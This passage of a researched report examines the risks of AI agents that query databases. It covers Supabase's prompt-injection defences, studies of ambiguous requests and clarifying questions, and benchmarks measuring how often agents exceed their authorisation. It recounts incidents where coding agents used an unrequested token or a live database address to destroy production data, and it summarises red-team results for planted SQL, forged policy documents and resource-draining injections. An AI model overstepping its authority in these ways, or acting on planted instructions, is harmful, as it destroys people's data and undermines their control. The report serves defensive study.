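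Supabase's measures fall into two groups. The first restricts what the server can do, whatever the model decides:

- Read-only mode runs every query as a database user that cannot write, and switches off the other tools that make changes.
- Project scoping confines the server to one project, where it could otherwise reach every project in the account.
- Feature groups let a developer choose which sets of tools the assistant can use.

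Supabase recommends read-only mode by default and includes it in the server address that its dashboard and documentation generate, but the server does not enforce it. According to the project's README in July 2026, read-only mode is an option that the developer adds to the address, and the short address in the README's set-up example leaves out both that option and project scoping. A developer who copies that example gets a server that can write to every project in the organisation.

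The second group is meant to influence the model. The server wraps query results in text that discourages the model from following any instructions inside them. Supabase tested this on less capable models, which are more susceptible to injection. It also experimented with using a language model to recognise dangerous content. Supabase reported that these approaches "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", and it calls the wrapping "not foolproof" in its current documentation. The model may not follow the wrapper, just as it may not follow a rule in the prompt template.

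Supabase called prompt injection the number one concern even in read-only mode, because planted text could get the assistant to display customers' personal details. The harm depends on who sees the answer. A developer entitled to the data sees details they didn't request, but whoever planted the text gets nothing unless the answer is passed on. Supabase therefore advises users to review the output before acting on it. It also recommends leaving on the setting that requires a person to approve each tool call, although it expects people to tire of doing so.

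Supabase's main recommendation is never to connect an AI agent directly to production data, the live records of a working business. If the agent is connected to a development database of invented customers instead, a planted ticket can't cause it to leak or destroy anything valuable. Supabase also tells developers not to give the server to their own customers, because it runs with the developer's permissions. That advice would not have helped in the demonstration, because the user there was a developer, whom the server was made for.

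Keeping a tool away from live data is a reasonable limit if the tool is meant for building and testing software. The support desk can't adopt this limit because its agent answers questions about real customers and tickets. The desk also can't make the whole agent read-only if managers are to close tickets through it.

### Attacks in the wild

A limited search of news coverage up to December 2026 found no documented case of attackers using this route against a live query-generating agent, but they do use indirect injection against other agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An agent reads a web page in much the same way as it reads a ticket. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt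 Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A company can report only an attack it has noticed, and the traces are easy to misread. In the test by Ma and colleagues, the reporting server deleted the user table, and the audit log recorded this as an administrative operation by an authenticated account.

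## Vague requests that fit more than one query

A vague request can lead to an unapproved query without any attacker. Suppose a manager at the support desk asks, "Who is our top customer?" Two customers stand out in the orders table:

| Customer | Number of orders | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 900 |
| B | 5 | 600 |

The agent might rank customers by how much they have spent:

```
SELECT customer_id
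FROM orders
GROUP BY customer_id
ORDER BY SUM(amount) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

This query returns customer A. If the agent writes COUNT(*) instead of SUM(amount), the query ranks customers by number of orders and returns customer B. Both queries run without an error and return a single row, and the manager has permission to read all the data they use. The manager sees only a name, so can't tell from the result that the agent misinterpreted the request, and may go on to ask for 20% off the top customer's next order.

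### A request as a set of queries

Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, give a formal definition of ambiguity. They write

*f*(*q*, *D*, *K*)

for the set of queries that correctly answer a question *q* on a database *D*, given background knowledge *K*, such as a company's definitions of its own terms. Equivalent queries count only once. The question is ambiguous if the set has at least two members, and unanswerable if it has none. When a question is ambiguous, the agent still runs one query, and the requester may have meant another.

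Two queries count as different if they would return different results for at least one possible set of database contents. If customer A had placed six orders, both queries above would return A, but the manager's question would still be ambiguous. An agent that misread it would be right by luck, and the same query could give the wrong answer a month later.

Background knowledge can reduce the number of queries that fit a request. If the company's documentation defines the top customer as the one who has spent the most, only the first query fits. Background knowledge can also cause ambiguity, for instance when the sales and finance teams have written different definitions.

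Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, attach a probability to each candidate query:

*Y* = {(*Q*₁, *p*₁), (*Q*₂, *p*₂), …, (*Q*ₙ, *p*ₙ)}

If these probabilities are accurate, an agent that never asks clarifying questions does best by running the most likely query. When that query has a probability of 0.6, the agent misreads four in ten such requests.

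A request can fit many queries because separate ambiguities multiply. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of ambiguous questions about real databases, includes a request for each nation's total revenue in 1995. Revenue could be before or after discounts, and could include or exclude returned goods. The nation could be the customer's or the supplier's, and the year could apply to any of four dates recorded for a sale. Together, these choices give 32 combinations. The support desk's request is also ambiguous, because its orders table includes refunds and "spent the most" could mean before or after them.

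### Seven types of ambiguity

In *AmbiSQL*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2025) sort the ambiguities they observed into seven types. The first three in the table concern the database, and the other four concern the language model's reasoning and knowledge.

| Type | What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AmbiSchema | Which table or column to use | "Oldest user" could go by age or by registration date |
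| AmbiValue | How the database records a value | "New York City", where the database has "NYC" |
| AmbiIntent | Which operation to perform | "Users by registration date" could call for sorting, grouping or filtering |
| AmbiSource | Whether a fact should come from the database or the model | "Players taller than Michael Jordan", where either could supply Jordan's height |
| AmbiContext | Details the model needs for its reasoning | "Exchange rate", with no currencies or date |
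| AmbiFallacy | What to do about a false assumption | The participants in an event that never took place |
| AmbiRef | How exactly to read a time or place | "After the 2018 World Cup" could mean after the final or after that year |

The AmbiSQL system uses this list to prompt a language model, which marks the ambiguous phrases in a request and writes a multiple-choice question about each. For "Fresno schools", the user would choose between the city and the county. The user can skip a question that seems irrelevant or type a different answer. The system then checks the clarified request for further ambiguities before passing it to the part that writes SQL. Ding and colleagues present AmbiSQL as a demonstration with 40 example requests and give no accuracy figures.

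Some of these types include requests that fall outside the formal definition. Someone who asks about New York City means only one thing, and the difficulty is finding the right spelling. A false assumption may leave no correct query, which Sullutrone and colleagues would call unanswerable. The list also has no type for ambiguous grammar, as in a request for "professors and students in engineering", where "in engineering" may or may not apply to the professors. It also omits requests that leave open how far the agent may go, which is a question of authority rather than meaning.

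Whether a phrase is ambiguous also depends on the schema. Hu and colleagues point out that "New York" could be a city or a state, but has only one reading in a database with a city column and no state column. They therefore classify each ambiguity both by its source in the language and by what it affects in the database. They class the choice between SUM and COUNT when finding the top customer as a computation ambiguity. All three models whose detection they analysed by type were poor at spotting computation ambiguities.

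### How often agents ask

Sullutrone and colleagues tested ten models in conversations with simulated users. Each ambiguous question had two readings, and the researchers ran a separate conversation for each, with a user who meant that reading. An agent that answered without asking could satisfy at most one of the two users, unless it returned both results.

In one version of the test, the researchers told the models what type of ambiguity each question contained. These were the average rates of correct queries for ambiguous questions about the BIRD databases:

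| Condition | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| The model cannot ask | 20.3% |
| The model can ask | 64.6% |
| The model learns the user's meaning in advance | 72.4% |

Once the simulated user had given a relevant reply to a clarifying question, the models were almost as accurate as when they had the intended meaning from the start. One question was usually enough.

When the models had to classify the questions themselves, they often failed to ask for clarification. They called about half of the ambiguous questions answerable, and asked for clarification in only 15% of those conversations, compared with 80% when the researchers supplied the correct type. The two models that classified best, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, asked in 0.8% and 3.0% of the conversations where they had misclassified the question.

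The models also tended to favor the same reading. Where at least five of them leaned toward one reading, 94% leaned toward the same one. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that a request is clear, because the models may share a default interpretation that the requester doesn't.

Language models wrote these questions and helped check them, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Two experts who reviewed a sample judged 83.1% of the reference queries correct and found both readings natural in 84.3% of the ambiguous cases.

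Models can recognize that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking what the user meant. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, over half of them ambiguous. Most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but none requested clarification more than about 5% of the time when asked to answer. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages lowered that rate further. These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the prompt told them to answer, so the rates may not carry over to a database agent instructed to ask.

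### Choosing the most useful question

An agent that has found several readings has to decide what to ask first. Qiu and colleagues use expected information gain, a measure from information theory. It starts from the entropy of the candidate queries, which is their uncertainty in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Two equally likely readings have an entropy of one bit. A question's expected information gain is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards, weighted by the probability of each answer. The agent asks the question with the highest expected gain, discards the candidates that conflict with the reply, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. It repeats this until one candidate passes a confidence threshold or there is nothing left to clarify.

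Suppose the agent sees four readings of "our top customer":

| Reading | Probability |
|---|---|
| Highest total value, all time | 0.4 |
| Most orders, all time | 0.3 |
| Most orders, this year | 0.2 |
| Highest total value, this year | 0.1 |

The four readings together carry 1.85 bits of uncertainty. The question "Do you mean by amount spent?" separates the first and last readings from the other two. Yes and no are equally likely, so the answer removes 1 bit, the most that any yes/no question can. Asking whether the manager means the customer who has spent the most of all time, which isolates the first reading, removes 0.97 bits, and asking whether the manager means this year removes 0.88. The agent should therefore ask about the amount spent.

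This rule evaluates only the next question, so it doesn't always lead to the shortest conversation. If the agent continues until a single reading is left, starting with the amount spent always takes two questions. Starting with the most likely reading takes one question 40% of the time, two 30% of the time and three 30% of the time, which is 1.9 on average. The comparison changes again if the agent can stop at a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, an agent that hears "yes" to the question about amount spent can stop there, because the all-time reading has a probability of 0.8, but it would be wrong in one out of five such cases.

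Qiu and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on 290 questions from the Spider benchmark. They chose questions where the model gave its most likely query a probability below 0.7. The final query was correct for 76.6% of the questions when the system chose what to ask by expected information gain, 70.1% when it chose at random, and 65.5% when it started with the rarest variants. Low confidence does not always mean a question is ambiguous, since a clear but difficult question can also cause it.

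The measure depends on the model's probabilities being reasonable, and it doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be. Naming the wrong customer in a report counts the same as giving the wrong customer a refund. A company could make its agent ask the user more readily before running a query that changes data.

### Questions the agent plans but never asks

Asking good questions achieves little if the agent stops too soon. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) studied this with requests from *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built by making clear requests vague. Annotators used loose terms such as "elderly people" or removed definitions from the reference material the agent can consult, then recorded which part of the correct query would fill each gap. A simulated user answers the agent's questions from these records and rejects attempts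 to get the whole solution.

Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. They kept only requests that it could solve when given every clarification in advance, so that failures would mostly reflect how it handled ambiguity. This left 171 requests in a set they call BIRD-Lite and 225 in BIRD-Full.

On BIRD-Lite, the agent wrote a correct query for 22.8% of requests when it had to answer at once and 74.3% when it could explore the database and ask questions freely. It still asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in an average request, so some of its correct answers rested on guesses.

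The researchers then told the agent to ask a fixed number of questions: two, four, six or ten. Accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten, but the later questions were less useful. With a budget of ten, the agent asked on average:

- 4.8 questions that matched a known ambiguity
- 2.9 that the user could answer but that weren't critical
- 1.8 that the user could not answer

There were only 3.6 known ambiguities per request, so some of the matching questions presumably asked about the same ambiguity. When the agent was free to decide how many questions to ask, it asked 2.3 on average, about as many as under the low budget, but it was right more often, perhaps because it could save its questions for the requests that needed them.

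A more selective approach is to have the agent plan its questions. The researchers instructed it to explore the database, write a ranked list of questions and ask them before writing the query. On BIRD-Lite, it planned 4.1 questions on average but asked 3.3. In the transcripts, it often became confident after a few answers or another look at the data and went straight to the query. It stopped mentioning the remaining questions without having decided that they were irrelevant.

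Li and colleagues' remedy, PlanPool, moves the list of questions from the conversation to the software around the model. The agent can view the list, ask the next question, add a question or explicitly drop one. The software doesn't accept a final query until the list is empty.

In one example, a user asks for a ranking of museum artifacts that need urgent care. The agent lists five questions to ask. It learns from the first answer that it should rank by a conservation index, so it drops a question about environmental risk that is now pointless. It learns from a later answer that no column holds the index and that it has to calculate it, so it adds a question about the formula.

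The agent changed its list for 34.5% of BIRD-Lite requests and 38.2% of BIRD-Full requests, usually by adding a question. The table compares three versions of the agent, and its last two columns split the wrong queries by whether the agent had asked about every known ambiguity.

| Set and method | Questions asked | Ambiguities covered | Correct queries | Wrong, with an ambiguity not asked about | Wrong, after asking about all of them |
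|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD-Lite, free to ask | 2.3 | 73.9% | 74.3% | 17.0% | 8.7% |
| BIRD-Lite, plan in the prompt | 3.3 | 80.8% | 79.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| BIRD-Lite, PlanPool | 4.2 | 87.5% | 81.3% | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| BIRD-Full, free to ask | 2.0 | 68.6% | 67.1% | 19.1% | 13.8% |
| BIRD-Full, plan in the prompt | 2.9 | 78.8% | 69.8% | 11.1% | 19.1% |
| BIRD-Full, PlanPool | 3.6 | 84.6% | 67.1% | 8.4% | 24.5% |

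PlanPool covered more ambiguities on both sets and roughly halved the errors in which the agent had left a question unasked. On BIRD-Full, though, it produced no more correct queries than the agent that asked freely. More of its errors were instead in the last column, where the agent had asked about every ambiguity and still got the query wrong. The study counts an ambiguity as covered once the agent asks about it, even if the agent doesn't use the answer properly.

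Li and colleagues also tried two simpler ideas that didn't help much. In one, the agent independently wrote a second query and asked more questions if the two queries disagreed. Accuracy on BIRD-Lite barely changed, at 74.9%. In the other, the agent received all the information about the database at the start. It then asked fewer questions, and its accuracy fell to 69.6%. Su and Cardie saw a similar result when they supplied Wikipedia passages.

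### The cost of asking

The extra computing costs little. On BIRD-Lite, an average request cost 32 cents with PlanPool and 36 cents with the agent that asked freely. The main drawback is the time users spend answering questions. A manager who has to answer ten questions to learn the name of the top customer might find it just as quickly by looking through the orders. People who tire of approving actions will probably tire of clarifying requests too.

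Huo and colleagues' benchmark simulates limited patience by giving an agent one turn to ask a clarifying question for each known ambiguity, plus an adjustable allowance. Hu and colleagues tested how such limits affect accuracy, using the model o4-mini on 311 tasks based on 101 questions. Most of the benefit came from the first three clarifying questions. The model wrote a correct query for 31.5% of tasks when the simulated user would answer only one, 39.6% with three, 39.9% with five and 43.7% with no limit.

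How the agent asks for clarification also affects how much effort the user needs. Hu and colleagues replaced the conversation with a panel that shows all the ambiguities at once, with a choice of readings for each and a slider for thresholds such as "high" spending. Accuracy was 42.4%, close to that of the unlimited conversation, with about half the user effort, as estimated from the amount of text the simulated user had to read and write.

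Eight people also tried both designs. They found the panel less frustrating than conversation (2.0 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale) but were about equally confident that the answer was correct (5.4 and 5.3). The sample is small, but the preference makes sense because recognising an intended meaning is easier than explaining it.

Models differ in how well they detect ambiguity. GPT-5, at its default setting, listed every real ambiguity in 59.2% of tasks, but in each of those tasks it also listed something unnecessary. The newer GPT-6 Sol listed every real ambiguity in 40.8% of tasks, and in 9.3% of tasks it did so without listing anything unnecessary. GPT-6 Sol was better at writing SQL once it had the correct readings, but GPT-5 got more final queries right, 57.9% against 51.8%. Asking too much hurt accuracy less than asking too little, but the user was simulated, so the test didn't capture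 how unnecessary questions might annoy real users.

For some requests, the agent can avoid the question by answering every reading. Hu and colleagues, for example, accept a result that includes both gross and net revenue. The manager could get a short table that shows A first by value and B first by number of orders. This doesn't work for requests that change data. An agent that closes tickets under both readings of "old" closes some that the manager wanted to keep open.

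### Readings the agent never considers

An agent can't ask about an ambiguity it hasn't identified. If its candidate readings don't include ranking customers by number of orders, expected information gain can't lead to a question about that reading. PlanPool has the same limit, because it tracks a question only after the agent has written it down.

In *What Is a Clarification?* (October 2026), Tang, Tomov and colleagues try to estimate which readings of a request a particular model can find. They distinguish world ambiguity, the full set of valid answers to a request, from model ambiguity, the valid answers that the model can give. One of their examples is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, but a model may know only one.

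They require three things of a clarification, meaning a reworded request that settles the ambiguity. It must have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be valid for the original request. Two clarifications that lead to the same answer count as the same. It follows that each valid answer corresponds to one group of equivalent clarifications, provided that at least one clarification exists for every answer. Their method, CircleClar, uses this correspondence as a check. For the top customer, it would work like this:

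1. The model lists all the queries that could answer the request, and repeats this several times. One of them counts orders.
2. For each distinct query, the model writes a clarified request, such as "Which customer has placed the most orders?"
3. The model writes five new queries from the clarified request alone. CircleClar keeps the reading if the original query is the most common result and accounts for at least 60% of the five.

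Tang and colleagues tested this on 96 ambiguous database requests. They compared the readings each method found with the readings the model could reliably turn into the right query once they were spelled out. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, falls when a method misses valid readings or includes wrong ones. With GPT-5.4-mini, CircleClar scored 56.4, compared with 53.3 for a single prompt to list all plausible queries. With GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored 48.6 and the single prompt scored 52.0. CircleClar did better on general-knowledge questions, especially with smaller models, but these results give little reason to prefer it for databases.

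With either method, GPT-5.5 found only a little over half of the interpretations it could write the right query for. It wrote the right query for the others only when the interpretation was stated in words. CircleClar's check can't add the missing interpretations because it only removes candidates.

Tang and colleagues also propose that the model should decline if it finds no valid answer, answer if it finds one, and ask if it finds two or more. They tested this rule only on general-knowledge questions, where CircleClar usually chose the right action more often than a model that decided for itself. A database agent that followed the rule would still answer "customer A" without asking if total value was the only interpretation it had found.

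A person who reviews the finished query may notice an interpretation of the request that the agent missed, but people miss interpretations too. Hu and colleagues annotated their questions themselves and spent about two and a half hours on each. On their second pass, they found errors in more than 60% of the questions, including ambiguities and interpretations they had missed the first time.

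## Requests that do not say how far the agent may go

Suppose a manager at the support desk asks the agent to "clear out the inactive accounts". Like "top customer", "inactive" fits several definitions. Even if the company's documentation defined it exactly, the request would leave other choices to the agent:

| Choice | Options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Which accounts | Those with no orders in the past year, or with no orders ever | Which customers the query affects |
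| What to do to them | Delete the rows, or archive them by marking them as closed | Whether the company can easily reverse the change |
| Where to do it | The production database, or the staging copy where developers try out changes | Whether the change affects real customers |

The definition of "inactive" identifies the data the manager wants to change. How far the agent may go in changing it depends on whether the manager wants the data deleted or archived, and whether the agent may work in production or staging.

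A manager can specify all of this and still not say how the agent may carry out the request. If the database blocks the deletion of customers who have orders on record, the agent could stop, or it could delete the orders first. The manager is allowed to delete orders too, so only the company's rule that a person must confirm deletions prevents the agent from deleting them.

*AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on underspecified tasks, distinguishes three outcomes: a diagnosis, a proposed change and an applied change. For the manager, these would be a list of inactive accounts, a draft query and a query that has already run. In the tests, agents followed unclear constraints less well and seldom asked for clarification.

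*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites a 1958 statement of American agency law, under which a human agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it. The paper's own standard for AI agents is more flexible. When an action depends on a claim, such as that only one reservation matches the one the user wants to cancel, the agent may act if it has seen evidence that settles the claim, if the user has resolved it, or if the agent discloses the assumption while the action can still be undone. By this standard, the support desk's agent could archive the accounts and then explain what it had assumed, but it could delete them before explaining only if the company had a way to restore them.

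### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents overstep. The team, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. From these they built 286 test tasks in ten domains, including office work, finance and healthcare. Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts:

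- the user's instruction
- the completion criteria, which define success
- the out-of-authorization actions, which fall outside what the user assigned

In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum, but did not authorise it to post there. The agent found the right fix but also published sensitive code in a forum reply. The study scored it separately for completing the task and for exceeding its authority.

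The agent's authority here depends on what the user assigned, not on what the software allows. The test environment lets the agent take the forbidden action, but the agent can always finish the task without it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but never states the limit unless asked.

The researchers tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness.

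| Model | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |

More reasoning made no difference overall, though it helped GPT-5.6 Sol and hurt Claude Sonnet 5. The harness mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

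Zhang and colleagues read too much into their results when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. Every task in their study contains something that might tempt or mislead the agent, and 118 of the 286 contain malicious material from a third party. On these tasks, the true rate could be higher than one in five, because they counted only the forbidden actions listed in each contract.

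The researchers sort the pressures on the agent into 14 types, two of which match the distinction in the manager's request. "Semantic ambiguity" means that a phrase has two separate readings. "Vague authorization scope" means that an instruction states an outcome but leaves unclear how far it extends, what it includes or when to stop. Other types include an expired instruction that still seems to apply, and a shortcut that takes fewer steps than the permitted route. The study doesn't give a rate for each type, so it can't show whether vague scope causes more overstepping than the others.

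In 87 pairs of otherwise matching tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6% of runs where the task contained a malicious injection. A defence that only detects attacks would therefore miss much of this overstepping.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask. They also often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, the agent's first question came after its first forbidden action.

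The limits of an instruction can be unclear even to a careful reader. In one task, the user asked the AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also included the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer thought this went beyond the request, but the AI model that scored the runs did not classify it that way.

### Stating the limit

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested a request much like the manager's. A user asked for a folder to be cleaned up that contained temporary files, project notes and a backup with the only copy of the credentials for a production database. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted every file. The paper calls this "a failure of authorization-scope inference, not capability", meaning that the agent misjudged what it was allowed to delete.

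In the same study, removing the sentence that stated the authorised scope raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). The survey suggests that the agent was responding to that sentence rather than working out the limits from the task. If so, an agent that behaves well in a test with explicit limits may behave worse with real requests, which often include none.

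*SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark, found the same behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks. The similarity to Zhang and colleagues' 19.2% means little, because both rates depend on how tempting the researchers made the tasks.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that models checking another agent's actions were better at separating authorised actions from unauthorised ones when the request stated its scope. The paper adds that a checker needs enough information to identify the target of an action. For example, a checker can't apply a rule against touching production if it can't tell which database is the production one.

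### PocketOS, April 2026

Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had been doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token, a key that lets one program give commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent used it to make Railway delete the storage volume that held the production data, which took nine seconds.

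The harmful step was an administrative command sent to Railway's own interface. It contained no SQL and never passed through the database engine, so no permission set inside the database could have blocked it.

Accounts of the loss differ because Crane's post came before the recovery. Crane wrote that the backups had been deleted with the volume and that PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old copy. The car rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving that Saturday to collect vehicles. The following day, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC that Railway's chief executive confirmed the recovery and said it took 30 minutes from the time he and Crane connected.

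Customers could not have counted on this. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee told another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, that deletions through this interface were immediate and permanent. Only deletions through the website's dashboard had a 48-hour recovery window. After the PocketOS case, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had extended the window to deletions through the interface.

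Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively had full rights. Abdelwahab answered that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Those options restrict where a token works, but Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. If the web domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

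### A live database used as a disposable one, July 2026

The second loss, on 28 July 2026, involved a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives a detailed account based on the developer's Reddit post. While reworking the site's comparison pages, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live Supabase database. The agent had permission to explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the schema and content on its own.

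The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the Prisma database toolkit that compares versions of a schema. The comparison used a shadow database, a disposable database where Prisma replays the recorded schema changes to work out the resulting schema. Prisma usually creates this database itself, but its documentation says users must set one up by hand if their hosting service doesn't allow this. The agent gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database, which Prisma wipes without asking for confirmation before it replays the changes.

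Prisma reset all 22 tables, deleting users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were lost entirely because the agent had used an outdated record of schema changes that didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

This was also an administrative command, but Prisma runs it by logging in to the database, so a read-only login would have prevented the wipe.

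According to Antipov's headline, the model confused the production environment with a test one. The command shows only that the agent gave the live database's address where a disposable database's belonged. It may have confused the two, or overlooked that Prisma would wipe whatever database it was given.

### Poor judgement or excessive rights

People can make the July mistake without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's forum, azarapersi describes running the same command with a production address and losing every table, and mentions no agent. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, bushmasterhtps reports the same error but doesn't say who or what ran the command.

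Will Madden of Prisma argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that such losses are failures of tools, not agents. Madden is promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, but the forum posts support the argument in this case. A command whose name suggests a harmless comparison could erase a database if given one wrong address.

The argument fits PocketOS less well. That agent took a credential it hadn't been given for the task and used it to make a deletion nobody had requested. When Crane asked why, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. Live Science cautions that models generate such text from patterns in their training and the conversation, so the "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The rule it quoted also applied specifically to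 commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, so it didn't clearly cover a hosting company's interface.

A clearer request might not have prevented either loss. If the PocketOS agent mistook the volume for part of staging, an instruction to stay within staging would not have stopped it. The July agent could have accepted a ban on deleting data and still run a command it treated as a comparison.

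In both cases, the agent could do the damage only because it had excessive rights. With a token that couldn't delete volumes, or a login that couldn't drop tables, the same decisions would have produced an error message. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the credentials for a production database from connecting to it directly and running any command.

The agents got those rights in different ways. The July developer deliberately granted access to the live database. Crane had not given the agent the Railway token and did not know that the token could delete a volume. To know what its agent could destroy, a company therefore has to check every credential the agent can reach, as well as the login it gave the agent.

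## How far the model can be trusted to refuse

An agent with excessive rights does no damage as long as its model refuses to use them. A developer can try to make refusals more reliable by choosing a better-trained model, writing rules into the prompt, or adding a second model (a guard model) that checks inputs, queries or results for signs of attack. All of these rely on a language model's judgement, so their value depends on how often that judgement fails.

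### 3,075 tests on six systems

Wang and colleagues built 350 attack texts, 25 for each of 14 techniques. For each technique, a language model wrote five templates that worked in different ways and fitted each to five business databases, using real table and column names. Google's BigQuery agent runs only SQL, which ruled out three techniques and left 275 texts. The other five systems (Databricks' Genie Code and the open-source DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) received all 350. The researchers also repeated the 350 on DB-GPT with three other models, bringing the total to 3,075 tests.

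The techniques served three goals, each with its own definition of success:

| Attacker's goal | Techniques | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack the agent | 6 | Any unauthorised effect, even within a single reply |
| Mislead the user | 4 | An answer within 10% of the false figure the attacker wanted |
| Drain resources | 4 | More than five times the tokens or time of a comparable harmless request |

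A hijacking attempt counts as a success if it produces even one improper reply, but the same label also covers a scheduled task that keeps running on the host computer after the session ends. On the open-source agents, between 59% and 77% of hijacking attempts had no effect. At most 9% on any agent reached the host, the network or files outside the agent's workspace, and none did on DB-GPT, which runs its code in an isolated container.

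In query injection, the hijacking technique closest to this report's subject, an attacker plants SQL in a cell or column comment and the model copies it into its next query. It succeeded in 0% of tests on Databricks, 24% on BigQuery, and between 0% and 48% on the open-source agents. Each rate is based on 25 tests, so one test changes it by four percentage points, and a result of 0% is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

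DeepAnalyze was the open-source agent with 0%, but good judgement is very unlikely to be the reason. It runs on a small specialised model with weaker safety training than the other agents' models. When the researchers planted a document that contradicted the database, DeepAnalyze reported the attacker's figure in all 25 tests.

### Changing the model

To separate the model's effect from that of the software around it, Wang and colleagues replaced only the model in DB-GPT. The table gives the success rates for five of the 14 techniques, and the last row is the average for all 14.

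| Technique | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted SQL (query injection) | 24% | 24% | 48% | 44% |
| Planted Python or shell commands | 68% | 44% | 16% | 48% |
| False claims about access rights | 24% | 4% | 16% | 0% |
| Forged policy document | 36% | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| Circular searches that waste resources | 56% | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| Average of all 14 | 36% | 17% | 17% | 18% |

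Each of the three replacement models cut the average rate to about half of DeepSeek's, a bigger improvement than Wang and colleagues suggest when they conclude that a different model shifts the risk without removing it. Against query injection, however, Gemini did no better than DeepSeek, and the other two models did worse. With 25 tests each, the gap between six successes and twelve could be chance, so the figures don't prove that GPT-5.2 is easier to fool in this way than DeepSeek. But they show no sign of the improvement a buyer would expect from the average.

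Models probably fail to refuse planted SQL because it doesn't look like something to refuse. Safety training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests and to distrust commands from strangers, but a line of SQL in a column comment resembles documentation on how to query that column, and a capable model is supposed to use documentation. Some of the misleading texts fooled all four models, apparently for the same reason. They contained an instruction to cap values at a threshold, presented as an ordinary statistical choice.

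The software around the model also matters. DB-GPT had a query injection rate of 24% with DeepSeek V3.2, while the open-source agent with the highest rate, 48%, used the same model. Changing DeepSeek's framework therefore made as much difference as replacing DeepSeek with GPT-5.2.

### Rules that stay in the prompt

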